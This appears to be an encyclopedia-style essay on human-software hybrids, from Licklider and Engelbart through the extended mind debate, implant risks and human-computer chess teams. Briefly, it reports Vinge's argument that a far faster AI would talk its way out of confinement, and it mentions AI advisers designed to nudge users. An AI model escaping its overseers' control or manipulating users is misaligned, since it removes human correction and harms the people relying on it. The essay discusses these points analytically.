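# Human-software hybrids and the safety of cognitively augmented people

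## Human-software hybrids and the idea of amplifying intelligence, 1960 to 1993

A human-software hybrid is a person and the software they think with, considered as one system. Examples include an accountant with a spreadsheet and a patient with an implant that turns brain signals into text. Raising a person's cognitive abilities is called augmentation. Drugs and genetic changes could also augment people, but most proposals since 1960 concern software. Computer scientists first proposed augmentation as a way to help people with hard problems. Since the 1990s it has also come up in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), because some writers hope that augmented people could keep pace with machines and would be safer than machines.

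Philosophers of human enhancement often draw a narrower line. On the usual distinction, which Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, set out, an enhancement changes how a person's body or mind functions, whereas a calculator merely does the multiplication in the person's place. They use "intellectual augmentation" for both. The idea of a hybrid follows their wider usage: a person with a calculator multiplies better than the same person without one, whether or not anything has changed inside the head. (The extended mind thesis, which dates from 1998, holds that some tools outside the head are parts of the mind, and it would blur the line further.)

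### A scale of coupling

Hybrids differ in coupling, or how closely the person and the software are joined. Coupling depends on how fast the two exchange information, whether the exchange ever stops, and whether it has to pass through fingers, eyes and ears. The table runs from loose coupling to the limiting case in which nothing separates the two.

| Software | A case | How the exchange runs |
|---|---|---|
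| Spreadsheet | A shopkeeper changes one price and watches the year's profit change | Typed numbers, when the person chooses |
| Search engine | A doctor looks up whether two drugs interact | Short typed questions, many times a day |
| Language model | A lawyer asks for objections to a draft and disputes the answers | Conversation in ordinary language |
| Always-on wearable | Glasses show a mechanic the right page of the manual, unasked | Continuous, without a request |
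| Reading implant | A person with paralysis operates a tablet by thought | Directly out of the brain, back through the eyes |
| Writing implant | A cochlear implant turns sound into electrical pulses for a deaf person | Directly into the nervous system |
| Upload | A simulation of one particular brain runs on a computer | No gap left to cross |

Implants are a kind of brain-computer interface, a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both. Most of these interfaces read signals. Erler and Müller mention patients who use them to control wheelchairs, speech synthesizers and robotic limbs, and they describe devices that also stimulate the brain as still in research and development. Some interfaces need no surgery. BrainCo sells a headband that picks up electrical activity through the scalp and estimates how attentive the wearer is. Some Chinese schools have tried it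 on pupils, though critics doubt that such headsets measure attention reliably.

The cochlear implant is an older and more successful device. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* counts it among the early successes of brain-computer interfaces. It restores a lost sense but gives its user no unusual ability. The scale ranks how closely a person is coupled to a machine, and closer coupling need not bring greater ability. A patient who moves a cursor by thought is more closely coupled to a machine than a lawyer using a language model, but may get far less intellectual help from it.

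Uploads come last because no biological part remains, so "hybrid" may no longer be the right word. MIRI imagines an upload running a million times faster than a brain. It would do about eleven and a half days of thinking in a second (MIRI's FAQ says 31 years, which would require a speedup of a billion). MIRI points out that the extra speed would not at first make the upload's thinking cleverer.

### Three questions

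Writers on hybrids have repeatedly asked three questions. The first is whether such people could match AI in ability, and whether they would be safe without anyone designing them for safety. The second is whether every user of software is already a partial hybrid. The third is whether people should delay augmentation until trustworthy AI exists, or delay AI until augmented people exist.

Whether hybrids can match AI in ability and whether their human part makes them safe are separate questions, but people often answer one and treat the other as settled. The first depends on what the person still contributes once the software is very good on its own. The second depends on who sets the hybrid's goals and chooses among its options, rather than who carries out the work. A student with a pocket calculator is safe mainly because the calculator adds so little ability. In a more capable hybrid, if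 the person makes those choices, the hybrid pursues what the person wants. That is reassuring only if the person wants things other people can live with, and continues to want them as their power grows, since a hybrid as capable as any machine could belong to a tyrant.

Fears about AI help explain the hope that a human part brings safety. Superintelligence is a mind far more capable than the best humans in almost every field, including wisdom and social skill in the definition that MIRI borrows from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what the people responsible for it intend. A machine acts on the goal its designers built in, which may differ from the goal they had in mind, and a more capable machine can achieve the wrong goal more thoroughly. MIRI's example is a superintelligence with the goal of maximizing human happiness. It might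 find it easier to rewire human brains so that people are happiest sitting quietly in jars than to build a world people would now recognize as good. Trustworthy AI, called "Friendly AI" in the texts of the 2000s, is AI whose goals and conduct people can rely on even when it is more capable than they are.

MIRI sees no reason to expect a superintelligent machine to have human-like motives unless it is an upload, which would start out with the motives of the person whose brain it copies. A person who uses software also starts out with human motives, and still has the original brain. This is the main argument for hybrids, but it leaves open how good a foundation human motives are.

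### Symbiosis and augmentation: Licklider and Engelbart

The idea of amplifying intelligence is slightly older than the practical proposals for doing it. The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby (1956) saw intelligence as basically selection. Listing the legal moves in a chess position takes little intelligence; the hard part is picking the right one. An intelligence amplifier would therefore let a person's modest power of selection control a much larger one.

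In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) gave the idea a practical form. He took the word "symbiosis" from biology, where it describes partners that cannot live without each other, such as the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. He thought existing computers were far too loosely "coupled" to people to help them think. He gave the example of a commander trying to direct a battle by computer. The commander formulates the problem today, spends tomorrow with a programmer, and next week, long after the battle is over, receives twenty feet of printed numbers that suggest a tactic to simulate.

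Licklider's evidence that closer coupling between people and computers would help was a record of his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. He spent about 85 per cent of what he had regarded as thinking time getting into a position to think: finding information, plotting graphs, instructing an assistant how to plot. In one case he wanted to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech against background noise, but each had measured the noise differently. He spent several hours on calculations to make the data comparable, and then saw what he needed to know in a few seconds. He noticed, with some embarrassment, that he had chosen which problems to attempt largely by whether the clerical work was feasible.

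Licklider was his own only subject, and he acknowledged this weakness. He also reported that his main activity was keeping records. As a rough estimate from his figure, if a machine did all the preparation instantly, a person could do between six and seven times as much thinking in the same hours. Loose coupling could therefore bring a large gain, but going further would require speeding up the remaining 15 per cent, the human part, or passing some of it to the machine.

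Licklider divided the labour between people and computers. People would frame the hypotheses, judge the results, deal with rare events that no program covered and, "at least in the early years", set the goals. Computers would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data and do the routine work between decisions. He noted that people instruct one another by stating goals but instruct computers by listing steps, and he expected computers eventually to devise their own procedures for goals that people gave them. A user of such a machine has less to specify and also less to check, which makes alignment a practical matter.

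Licklider expected the partnership to be temporary. He was willing to concede "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone", and he placed symbiosis in the interim. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would do little militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. He calculated that this left five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or 500. On this view, hybrids match or beat machines for a period of unknown length.

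Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, made a more systematic proposal two years later in a report for the Air Force. To augment human intellect, as Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, defined it, is to increase a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. His examples of people with such problems ranged from diplomats to designers. His main contribution was a choice of unit. Instead of studying the person or the machine separately, he proposed to study a trained human being together with four means of augmentation:

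- artifacts, the physical objects with which people handle things and symbols;
- language, including the concepts into which a person divides the world;
- methodology, the procedures by which a person organizes work on a problem;
- training, which brings the person's skill with the other means to the point where it is useful.

Engelbart observed that a person with all the ordinary human capacities, but without the cultural background, could not drive a car through traffic or request a book from a library. Such a person lacks the learned procedures that break a large task into steps small enough for a human mind. A new computer therefore adds little until its users develop and learn new methods, and a change in any one of the means leads to changes in the rest. Engelbart also tested the effect of a worse tool by tying a brick to a pencil and measuring how much it slowed people's writing. He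 concluded that intelligence is unlikely to be what limits a person's effectiveness, and saw no reason why intellectual gains should not be comparable to the gains in personal travel since the days of horses and sailing ships. He offered no measurement to support this hope.

Engelbart illustrated the proposal with an architect working at a screen about three feet on a side, with a computer he called the "clerk". The architect enters the slabs and walls of a house on a steep site, and the clerk redraws the scene and calculates that one window will dazzle drivers between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect makes all the decisions about the house. Engelbart's group demonstrated a working system with windows, hypertext and graphics in San Francisco on 9 December 1968. Much of what they showed later became an ordinary part of personal computing.

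His research strategy was to pursue the quickest gains first and use the increased effectiveness to pursue the next ones. He therefore wanted to begin with computer programming, since better programmers could build better tools for programmers, who could use them to build still better ones.

### Good's intelligence explosion

In October 1962, the month of Engelbart's report, the British statistician I. J. Good gave a talk in Los Angeles about machines designing better machines without people in the loop. (The date comes from Good's own note on his text, which flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964* reprints.) The talk grew into a paper, and *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gave the argument its standard form. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines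 is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, which could do the same, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is a short statement of the alignment problem. Alan Turing had seen the danger before Good did. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, Muehlhauser (2012) quotes him saying in 1951 that he expected machines to take control at some stage. But Good also thought delay was dangerous, and he opened his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but no one did.

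Good's argument leaves room for hybrids at the start, since a programmer with good tools can build better ones, as Engelbart planned. But a machine that designs its successor can change the whole designer from one generation to the next, whereas a hybrid that improves its software keeps the same brain, and the work that only the brain can do takes as long as before. To keep up with an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described, a hybrid would have to either shrink that share of the work towards nothing, leaving the person to contribute little, or change the brain itself.

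### Vinge's easier road

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, brought the two lines of thought together at a NASA symposium in March 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years and end the human era soon afterwards. He said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four ways it might happen: computers could become superhumanly intelligent by themselves; large networks could "wake up" together with their users; interfaces could become so intimate that their users count as superhuman; or biologists could improve the human brain. He called the routes through networks and interfaces Intelligence Amplification (IA), and thought it very likely that they were much easier than AI.

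His reason was that in humans the hardest development problems are already solved. Building on a person starts with a working mind, while building one from nothing requires first finding out what a mind is and then making machines that are all of that. He also said that IA was already under way, mostly without its developers recognizing it. He thought a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test in existence.

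Several of the projects he recommended needed only the computer science of the day. He proposed that chess tournaments admit teams of people and computers, because admitting computers had stimulated AI and admitting teams might do the same for IA. He thought decision-support programs were too much like oracles and should take guidance from the user as well as give it. He also wanted interfaces that did not tie people to a desk, and software that made groups more effective than their individual members. He thought the Internet was advancing fastest of all and might bring on superhuman intelligence before anything else.

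Vinge also considered direct links to the brain. A slow link might be feasible without precise knowledge of the brain, since people could learn to use it, and even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke victims. A connection to the optic nerve could carry perhaps a million bits per second, but its builders would need to know the fine structure of the visual system and place an enormous web of electrodes very precisely. Adding a link to the brain's existing channels, rather than using one of them, would be far harder still. These difficulties led Vinge to suggest experiments on animal embryos, whose brains might grow around the electrodes. The case for augmentation as an easier road is therefore weaker when the coupling is close, because it then requires much of the knowledge of the brain that augmentation was supposed to make unnecessary.

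Vinge also distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a different quality. He suggested that a dog's mind run at high speed might never reach a human insight, even after the equivalent of a thousand years, although a cleverly rewired one might. The same doubt applies to hybrids in which the software only speeds a person up.

Vinge had initially hoped that amplifying people would prove the safer course, but he admitted that his own survey had not supported this. He was sure only that the proposals deserved consideration and might give humanity more options. One reader of his draft objected that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite". Vinge remarked that if politicians used software for running meetings, it would simply enforce the power of whoever wrote the rules. He worried more about human nature, because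 evolution has left people with a habit of treating competition as deadly. A creature built from scratch might be more benign than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon".

That comparison is weaker than it sounds, since Vinge claimed only "might possibly" for the machine, and he was no more confident of controlling AI. He argued that an intelligence thinking a million times faster than its keepers would talk its way out of confinement, and that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less capable, so competitors would prefer the dangerous version. He expected the same rivalry to defeat any ban, because a country that forbids an advance ensures that someone else gets it first. If he was right, it would be hard to hold back either augmentation or AI so that the other could come first.

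Vinge reasoned that a mind that lives indefinitely must keep growing, and he asked what kinship it could still feel, once it had become vast, with the person it used to be. Even a well-meaning person might not remain a safeguard after augmentation on that scale, because they could end up with little sympathy for unaugmented humans.

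## Whether every software user is already a partial hybrid, from 1998

Vinge remarked in 1993 that people were already amplifying their intelligence without recognizing it, but he left open how literally to take this. A person who looks things up may just be a person with a useful object. *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) made the stronger claim that a tool is part of someone's mind when it plays the right role in their thinking. A note under the title lists the two philosophers in order of their degree of belief in this view, with Andy Clark first.

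If "The Extended Mind" (1998) is right that a mind can include tools outside the body, anyone who keeps their appointments in a phone may literally be a hybrid. Entrepreneurs and writers on AI have since used similar ideas to argue that people have already merged with their software, so a brain implant would be more of the same. That conclusion could be false even if the paper's thesis about minds is true.

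### Otto's notebook and the parity principle

Clark and Chalmers begin with the computer game Tetris, in which players rotate falling shapes to fit them into slots. Rotating a shape ninety degrees mentally takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while rotating it with a button takes about 300, including about 200 to select the button. The cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, who calculated these figures, found that players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, so pressing it is part of working out the answer. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a neural implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. They expect readers to count the implant's work as thinking, and they see no relevant difference between the implant and the button except that the button is outside the skull.

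This reasoning became known as the parity principle, which holds that something outside the head is part of thinking if it does a job that people would readily call thinking had it happened inside the head.

Clark and Chalmers's best-known example concerns belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in the notebook he always carries and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it, since people hold most of their beliefs without thinking about them most of the time. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook. They then imagine a twin whose body and brain are identical to Otto's, but who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake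 and now walks there. Since the two brains are the same, the difference in the men's beliefs must lie in their notebooks.

Four features of Otto's notebook make the case persuasive. It is constantly available, and he rarely acts without it when it would be relevant. He can consult it easily. He automatically trusts what he reads there. He also endorsed each entry when he wrote it down. Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether this last feature is necessary, because people might acquire beliefs subliminally or through memory tampering. They thought the Internet would probably fail the test, except for someone "unusually computer-reliant, facile with the technology, and trusting", a description that now fits many phone owners.

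Other differences between Otto and Inga matter less to them. Otto cannot read his notebook in the dark, but Inga also loses access to her memory when she sleeps. Inga's link to her memory is probably much faster than Otto's link to his notebook. They argue that speed is not decisive by describing Lucy, whose unusual biology makes her memory slow but who still believes what she retrieves from it. On this account, a tool can be part of a mind without a fast connection or surgery.

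Clark developed the consequences for technology in his 2003 book *Natural-Born Cyborgs*. He thought it unimportant whether a cyborg's machinery is inside the body. He held that human brains are special because they so readily form close working relationships with tools, and that people were cyborgs in this sense long before electronics. The best tools become transparent, so the user attends to the task and forgets the device. For example, if a stranger asks whether you know the time, you may say yes before you look at your watch. Clark also discussed dangers, including intrusion and loss of control, and did not treat a long history of merging with tools as proof that the next merger would go well.

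### Part of the mind, or a support for it?

In *The Bounds of Cognition* (2001), the philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected that something can be coupled to a mind without being part of it. One of Clark and Chalmers's own analogies illustrates the difficulty. Fish swim efficiently partly by exploiting swirls in the water, some of which they create with their tails, and Clark and Chalmers describe the fish and the swirls together as a swimming machine. A critic can accept this and still deny that the water is part of the fish.

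Adams and Aizawa also wanted a test for what counts as thinking. They argued that brain states have meaning of their own, whereas ink marks mean "53rd Street" only because people agree on how to read them. Clark answered that a system can think even if some of its parts lack such meaning. Someone who solves a logic problem by imagining overlapping circles relies on a convention about what the overlap stands for, and is still thinking. As for coupling, he did not claim that a notebook thinks by itself, any more than a single neuron does.

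Robert Rupert proposed a simpler view in 2004, in which the notebook supports Otto's thinking but the thinking stays inside his head. On this view, psychologists can explain what Otto does without redrawing the limits of the mind. Rupert added that external records lack typical features of human memory. For example, people remember material better if they produced it themselves, while a notebook preserves a copied sentence as well as an original one. Clark replied that a creature whose built-in memory lacked these quirks would still have a memory. Other defenders of the extended mind rely less on resemblance. *From computers to cultivation* describes a complementarity principle alongside parity, under which a tool can belong to a cognitive system because it does something different from the brain and adds to what the brain can do.

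Much of this dispute does not affect whether software users are hybrids. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* distinguishes two readings of the thesis. The narrow reading holds that some tools are proper parts of a person's mind, while the broader one holds only that the person and the tool together form a hybrid system. Rupert can reject the narrow reading and still agree that Otto finds more museums with the notebook than without it. Engelbart's unit of study, a trained person together with their tools, requires only that the tools help the person in this way. In this modest sense, every regular user of software is a partial hybrid.

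The dispute affects why it is wrong to alter someone's notebook. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with a person's surroundings may sometimes have the same moral significance as interfering with the person. If Rupert is right, someone who changes Otto's entries damages his property and deceives him, but doesn't affect his mind until he reads them.

### Four tools and Otto's conditions

The table applies the conditions to four tools. In each case, a person wants the address of a museum. The implant is a hypothetical device that stores information and delivers it directly to the brain.

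| Tool | Constantly available | Easily consulted | Automatically trusted | Endorsed earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otto's notebook | Yes, except in the dark or the shower | Yes, he turns to the page | Yes | Yes, he wrote every entry |
| Phone | Yes, while the battery lasts | Yes, with a few taps | Usually, for the owner's own notes; less so for search results | Yes for the owner's notes, no for search results |
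| Language model | Usually, unless the connection fails or the maker withdraws it | Yes, though the wording of the question can change the answer | Depends on the user | No, the answer did not exist before the question |
| Implant with stored information | Yes, even in the shower | Yes, without hands or eyes | Probably, since an answer might feel like a memory | Only if the user chose the contents |

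The implant could be more available and easier to use than the notebook, and at least as trusted. The phone's result is mixed, much like that of the 1998 computer, on which Clark and Chalmers thought certain files might qualify.

Whether a language model counts as part of a user's extended mind depends largely on how they use it. A person who asks it about everything and believes the answers meets the condition of automatic trust. Someone who checks the answers elsewhere doesn't meet it, so they have a weaker claim to an extended mind but are safer from the model's mistakes. The conditions describe how fully a person has absorbed a tool, and a person who has absorbed it fully has fewer chances to catch its errors. Only the condition of earlier endorsement requires the user to have consciously accepted the contents, and Clark and Chalmers were willing to drop it.

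### How a language model differs from a notebook

Otto's notebook returns what he put into it, whereas a language model composes an answer when asked, and instructions that the user did not write can change the answer. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) give an example in *ChatGPT, extended*. They put 58 of Clark's publications, nearly a million words, into a database and connected it through an app to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. When someone asks a question, the app finds the passages closest to it in meaning and sends them to the model with the question.

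The three authors compared the model's answers to 20 questions with and without the database. When they asked "Who is Otto?" without the database and with the standard instruction to be a helpful assistant, the model commented on the Germanic origins of the name. When they instructed it to impersonate Andy Clark and asked the same question, still without the database, it recognized Otto from the thought experiment. An app's users may never see this background instruction, and the app's maker can rewrite it at any time.

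Smart and his co-authors were mainly interested in whether a database can extend a language model, the reverse of Otto's case. Smart, the lead author, concluded that this one did not, although his co-authors do not all agree about the reason. Otto decides to open his notebook, whereas the model only receives the results of searches that the app triggers. Smart also asks why the app should count as part of the model's extended system, when the model could equally be part of the app's. A similar doubt can arise about people whose glasses give them advice unasked, because they receive what the software has selected, whereas someone who types a question starts the exchange.

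Clark generally holds that the person remains at the centre, writing that "Cognition is organism centered even when it is not organism bound". *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes this passage and disputes it, on the ground that the Internet allows systems in which people extend a machine. In *Extending the Predictive Mind*, Clark (2022) explains how a brain might bring tools into its thinking. The brain selects actions by predicting their results, and looking something up is one such action. Otto opens the notebook because he expects it to help. This explanation fits software that waits for a request better than software that acts without one.

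In *What Generative AI Reveals About the Human Mind*, Clark (2024) also describes what generative AI lacks. A person learns what happens when you tread on a cat's tail by doing it, and can then understand sentences about it. Language models, Clark wrote, had only a "verbal fossil trail" of such actions and could not practically intervene in the world to test what they had learned. That limitation no longer holds in general. By 2025 Smart and colleagues were describing models that search the Web and call on other services without an explicit instruction. Clark remains optimistic about hybrids. In an interview that Stephen Downes quotes, Clark expects people to extend their minds routinely with personalized AI, provided that the information is "properly integrated" with what the brain knows.

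It is hard to say what integration means when the software does some of the reasoning. A writer who accepts a suggested sentence has neither composed it unaided nor looked it up. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, coined "midtended" for this middle ground between what a person intends from within and what a tool adds from outside. Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts*, worry that in classrooms the software will often replace the student's thinking. Software that did so would hardly be an extension of the student's mind.

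Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, also see a break with the past. Earlier tools took over particular functions such as memory and calculation, and left people to interpret the results. Generative AI produces explanations, weighs evidence and recommends actions, and it can shape what people notice before they start to deliberate. Their response is to treat the person and the AI as one system in which each constrains the other, with the person keeping responsibility for goals and values. They regard this as a better route to alignment than controlling the AI from outside. Their paper states a position and does not test it, although they suggest a measure: how far a person's conclusions diverge from the AI's suggestions under matched conditions. (Experiments since 2023 have examined how language models change users' judgment.)

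### From "already hybrids" to "nothing new"

At a technology conference in June 2016, Elon Musk said that people were already cyborgs because their phones and computers gave them something like superpowers. He later used the idea to argue for brain implants. Strad, a recent graduate writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains the reasoning in more detail. Laptops gave people more information, phones let them reach others anywhere, and language models help them generate ideas. An implant would make the connection to such tools more seamless. Strad thinks the physical link matters less than the fact that a person with these devices is already noticeably different from one without. But Strad also has doubts, because present tools leave their users feeling like ordinary people and it is unclear whether someone connected to a superintelligence would control it.

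*Instrumental succession* makes a more academic version of the argument. It calls the merger of humans and AI "a present reality" because language models grew out of human thought and use human concepts to reason. This shows that models resemble people, but it doesn't show that people have merged with them, since a library also consists of human thought and people don't merge with it by living nearby.

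Clark and Chalmers's parity principle concerns what counts as thinking, so it doesn't imply that implants are safe because phones are. They began with an implant, which they expected readers to accept as part of someone's thinking, and concluded that a button could be part of it too. The popular inference reverses this argument, starting with a phone that people accept as reasonably safe and concluding that an implant is also safe. But two ways of thinking can differ greatly in risk, just as a driver going 200 kilometres an hour is far more likely to die in a crash than one going 20. This is true even though both are driving and there is no speed at which driving suddenly becomes dangerous.

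At least four properties relevant to safety differ between a notebook and an implant, and one is reversibility. Otto can put his notebook down, but removing an implant requires surgery. Erler and Müller list scarring, bleeding, infection and brain damage among the risks of implanted electrodes. Loosely coupled tools can also be hard to give up. Otto would lose many of his beliefs along with the notebook, and Clark and Chalmers think brains develop around the tools people learn with. But Otto can copy his entries into another notebook, whereas the owner of an implant needs someone who can service it. Oliveira (2025), in *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability*, proposes maintainability as a further condition for counting AI as part of a mind.

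Speed matters because typing and reading give people time to change their minds. Saving 700 milliseconds on a move in Tetris is harmless, but when someone sends a payment or a message, it could take away the time in which they would have noticed a mistake. Erler and Müller ask whether an automatic thought, which a person has little control over, could trigger a harmful command through a brain-computer interface. If so, a recording that traced the command to the person's brain would not be enough to determine whether they were responsible for it.

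The number of people who can alter the tool also rises sharply, well before surgery is involved. Someone has to get hold of Otto's notebook to alter it, but a phone can be changed remotely. Autonomy's *The ethics of extension* points out that people have extended their memory and navigation into devices that other parties own, monitor and partly manipulate. The maker of a language model can change it for all its users at once. Erler and Müller warn that a company could design an AI adviser to nudge people towards choices that benefit the company, and that a malicious outsider could hijack an implant. Clark and Chalmers, who considered tampering only briefly, noted that a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain too, so the possibility of tampering does not disqualify Otto's notebook. That is a fair point about belief, but it does not make the two kinds of tampering equally likely.

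Finally, the user may be less able to inspect the tool. Otto can leaf through his notebook and might spot an entry in someone else's handwriting. The makers of the Clark database could list the passages their app supplied, but had to judge from the wording of the answers whether the model had used them. With an implant, the user might not even know that an answer came from outside. Clark and Chalmers quote a scene from Maureen McHugh's novel *China Mountain Zhang* in which the narrator disconnects from a computer system, wonders what time it is, and the answer, 10:52, arrives. He asks how he can tell what is the system and what is Zhang. Gutoreva and colleagues stress that people judge information partly by remembering where they got it. They could not do this if the software's answers felt like their own memories.

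These properties can change independently. An implant that its user can switch off and nobody can update remotely could be safer in some respects than a phone. How closely a person is coupled to software is therefore an unreliable guide to risk, and even if we are already hybrids, it doesn't follow that closer coupling is safe.

### Drawing a line

The inference is more persuasive as an objection to bans and delays. Anyone who wants to ban or delay augmentation has to say where it begins, and every possible line has awkward cases. A line at the skin would permit a headband that reads brain signals but forbid a cochlear implant. A line between treatment and enhancement also fails, since Erler and Müller deny that the distinction is strict. An interface that lets a paralysed person control a computer by thought restores an ordinary ability by giving them an extraordinary one. *Mind Everywhere*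 expects cyborgs and other composite beings that do not fit easily into the categories of human and machine. A ban on using software to raise ability would cover spreadsheets. Wherever officials put the line, manufacturers could design products just inside it, and their lawyers could ask what harm one more small step would do.

Any rule has these drawbacks, but the law often accepts them. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour can prevent deaths even though nobody can show that 49 is safe and 51 is dangerous. Clark and Chalmers treat their own thesis similarly. They allow that intermediate cases may have no answer, but insist that this does not make the central cases unclear. A notebook is clearly different from an implant that its maker can rewrite overnight, even if nobody can say where between them the important change occurs.

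Regulators could also write rules about the properties themselves, such as requirements that users be able to refuse an update, see the sources of an answer, or stop using a device without losing what they have stored in it. Such rules would apply to many phones and language models as well as to implants. Musk's remark still has some force here, because anyone who objects to implants on these grounds has reason to object to much of the software already in use. The extended mind thesis would strengthen that objection. If Otto's notebook is part of Otto, a company that secretly changes the software its users rely on may be interfering with the users themselves.

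## Human-machine teams compared with machines alone, from chess in 1998 to today

If every regular user of software is a partial hybrid, then hybrids are common, but how able they are is a separate question. A person usually does better with a good program than without it. Matching AI is harder, because the program can also work alone, and its user may be making its results worse. Chess has an unusually long record of such teams. Vinge proposed in 1993 that tournaments admit teams of people and computers, and Garry Kasparov, the world's best-known player, tried something similar in 1998.

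### Kasparov at León

Garry Kasparov lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. In June 1998, in León, Spain, he played Veselin Topalov of Bulgaria in the first match of Advanced Chess, in which each player could consult a computer during the game. According to History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event*, Kasparov used Fritz 5 and Topalov used ChessBase 7.0. Both programs gave access to a database of a million games and could run several chess engines, which search ahead and evaluate moves.

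Kasparov and Topalov drew the match 3–3, with two wins each and two draws, The Independent reported at the time. Kasparov had recently beaten Topalov easily without computers. Hartston's newspaper column *Chess* (1998) gives the score of a quickplay match as 4–0, while ChessBase's *A history of cheating in chess (4)* mentions a 5–1 win. Either these were different matches or one of the scores is wrong. The engines may have narrowed the gap by catching tactical oversights, since the weaker player makes more of them. ChessBase credits Topalov with using Fritz efficiently to defend. Six games are too few to be sure that the engines narrowed the gap.

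Kasparov won the playoff, a five-minute game that left the players no time to consult their laptops. A columnist in The Independent called it the only decent chess of the event. The following year Viswanathan Anand beat Anatoly Karpov 5–1 at León, as The Independent reported. ChessBase noted that Karpov had little experience of operating a computer, whereas Anand was an expert user of its software. Skill with the engine therefore seemed to matter as well as skill at chess. No engine played alone in either match, so neither result could show whether a team was stronger than its machine.

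### Two amateurs with three computers

The PAL/CSS Freestyle tournament of 2005 was a better test, because its rules allowed any combination of people and computers. About 50 teams from twenty countries entered the online qualifier, according to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*. Nine advanced to the main event, where grandmasters and prominent computer teams joined them. Each side had 60 minutes per game, plus 15 seconds per move.

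A team called ZackS won the tournament. In the final it beat the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had the help of computers and a strong human colleague, by 2½ points to 1½. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reported that ZackS was two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton (rated 1685) and Zackary Stephen (rated 1398). Some of the grandmasters in the field were rated about 1,000 points higher. Under the rating formula, a player rated 1,000 points below an opponent is expected to score about three points in a thousand games. The pair used three ordinary computers and finished ahead of Hydra, a powerful chess machine. Some spectators suspected that Kasparov was secretly helping them. He denied it, and said the rules would have allowed help from anyone.

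The winners explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They chose a few candidate moves, usually three or fewer, from experience or because the engines agreed on them. Each player then analysed different lines, and they compared the evaluations of their two main engines, Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. They had studied how each engine evaluated particular kinds of position, and they tried to look further ahead than the engines searched.

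In the third game of the final, for example, the two amateurs played an opening that Stephen had tested in hundreds of games with engines, and he had found their sixteenth move in a correspondence game. On move 23, almost every engine preferred a quiet pawn move. The amateurs moved their queen instead, because this would force Dobrov's queen out of the way of his own pawns, and they went on to win. Their method also had drawbacks. They ran short of time in very complex positions, and in an earlier match they wasted a promising position when they argued about a move and missed the best one.

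In Ashby's terms, the amateurs selected from the moves the engines supplied, and also selected which engine to believe. The evidence for their contribution is suggestive but thin. The final lasted only four games, and ZackS had several engines and had prepared extensively, so the result doesn't compare one engine with and without a person. But ChessBase reported that Cramton later qualified for the final of another freestyle tournament under a new name, which makes luck a less likely explanation. By then several of the finalists were computer chess specialists.

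It is harder to say when people stopped adding strength. Engines on ordinary hardware now play far better than any person, and someone who overrules one during an hour-long game is usually making a mistake. Correspondence chess gives people a better chance to contribute, since players have days to think about a move and the official rules allow engines. At the highest level, nearly all correspondence games now end in draws. This may be because people no longer add anything, or because good play by both sides leads to a draw, in which case the results would not show whatever people still add.

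### The cyborg period

People once played chess better than machines, then human-machine teams seem to have outperformed both for some years, and now human help no longer improves the machines' play. The cyborg period is the middle stage, when teams in a field outperform both people alone and machines alone. It can begin and end at different times in different fields, and some fields may skip it or never leave it.

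A simple calculation shows what can bring it to an end. Suppose a machine answers a share *m* of questions correctly and a person reviews every answer. The person corrects a share *c* of the machine's errors and spoils a share *s* of its correct answers. The team's accuracy is then

*m* + *c*(1 − *m*) − *sm*

and the team beats the machine only if *c*/*s* is greater than *m*/(1 − *m*). If the machine is right half the time, the person helps by correcting errors at a higher rate than they spoil correct answers. If it is right 90 per cent of the time, the person has to be nine times as likely to correct an error as to spoil a correct answer. At 99 per cent, the ratio rises to 99.

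The length of the cyborg period therefore depends on how fast the machine improves and how well people can recognize the errors it still makes. A person who makes the same mistakes as the machine is of little use as a reviewer, even if they are good at the task. People can sometimes find errors they would not have spotted on their own, as Cramton and Stephen did by checking one engine against another.

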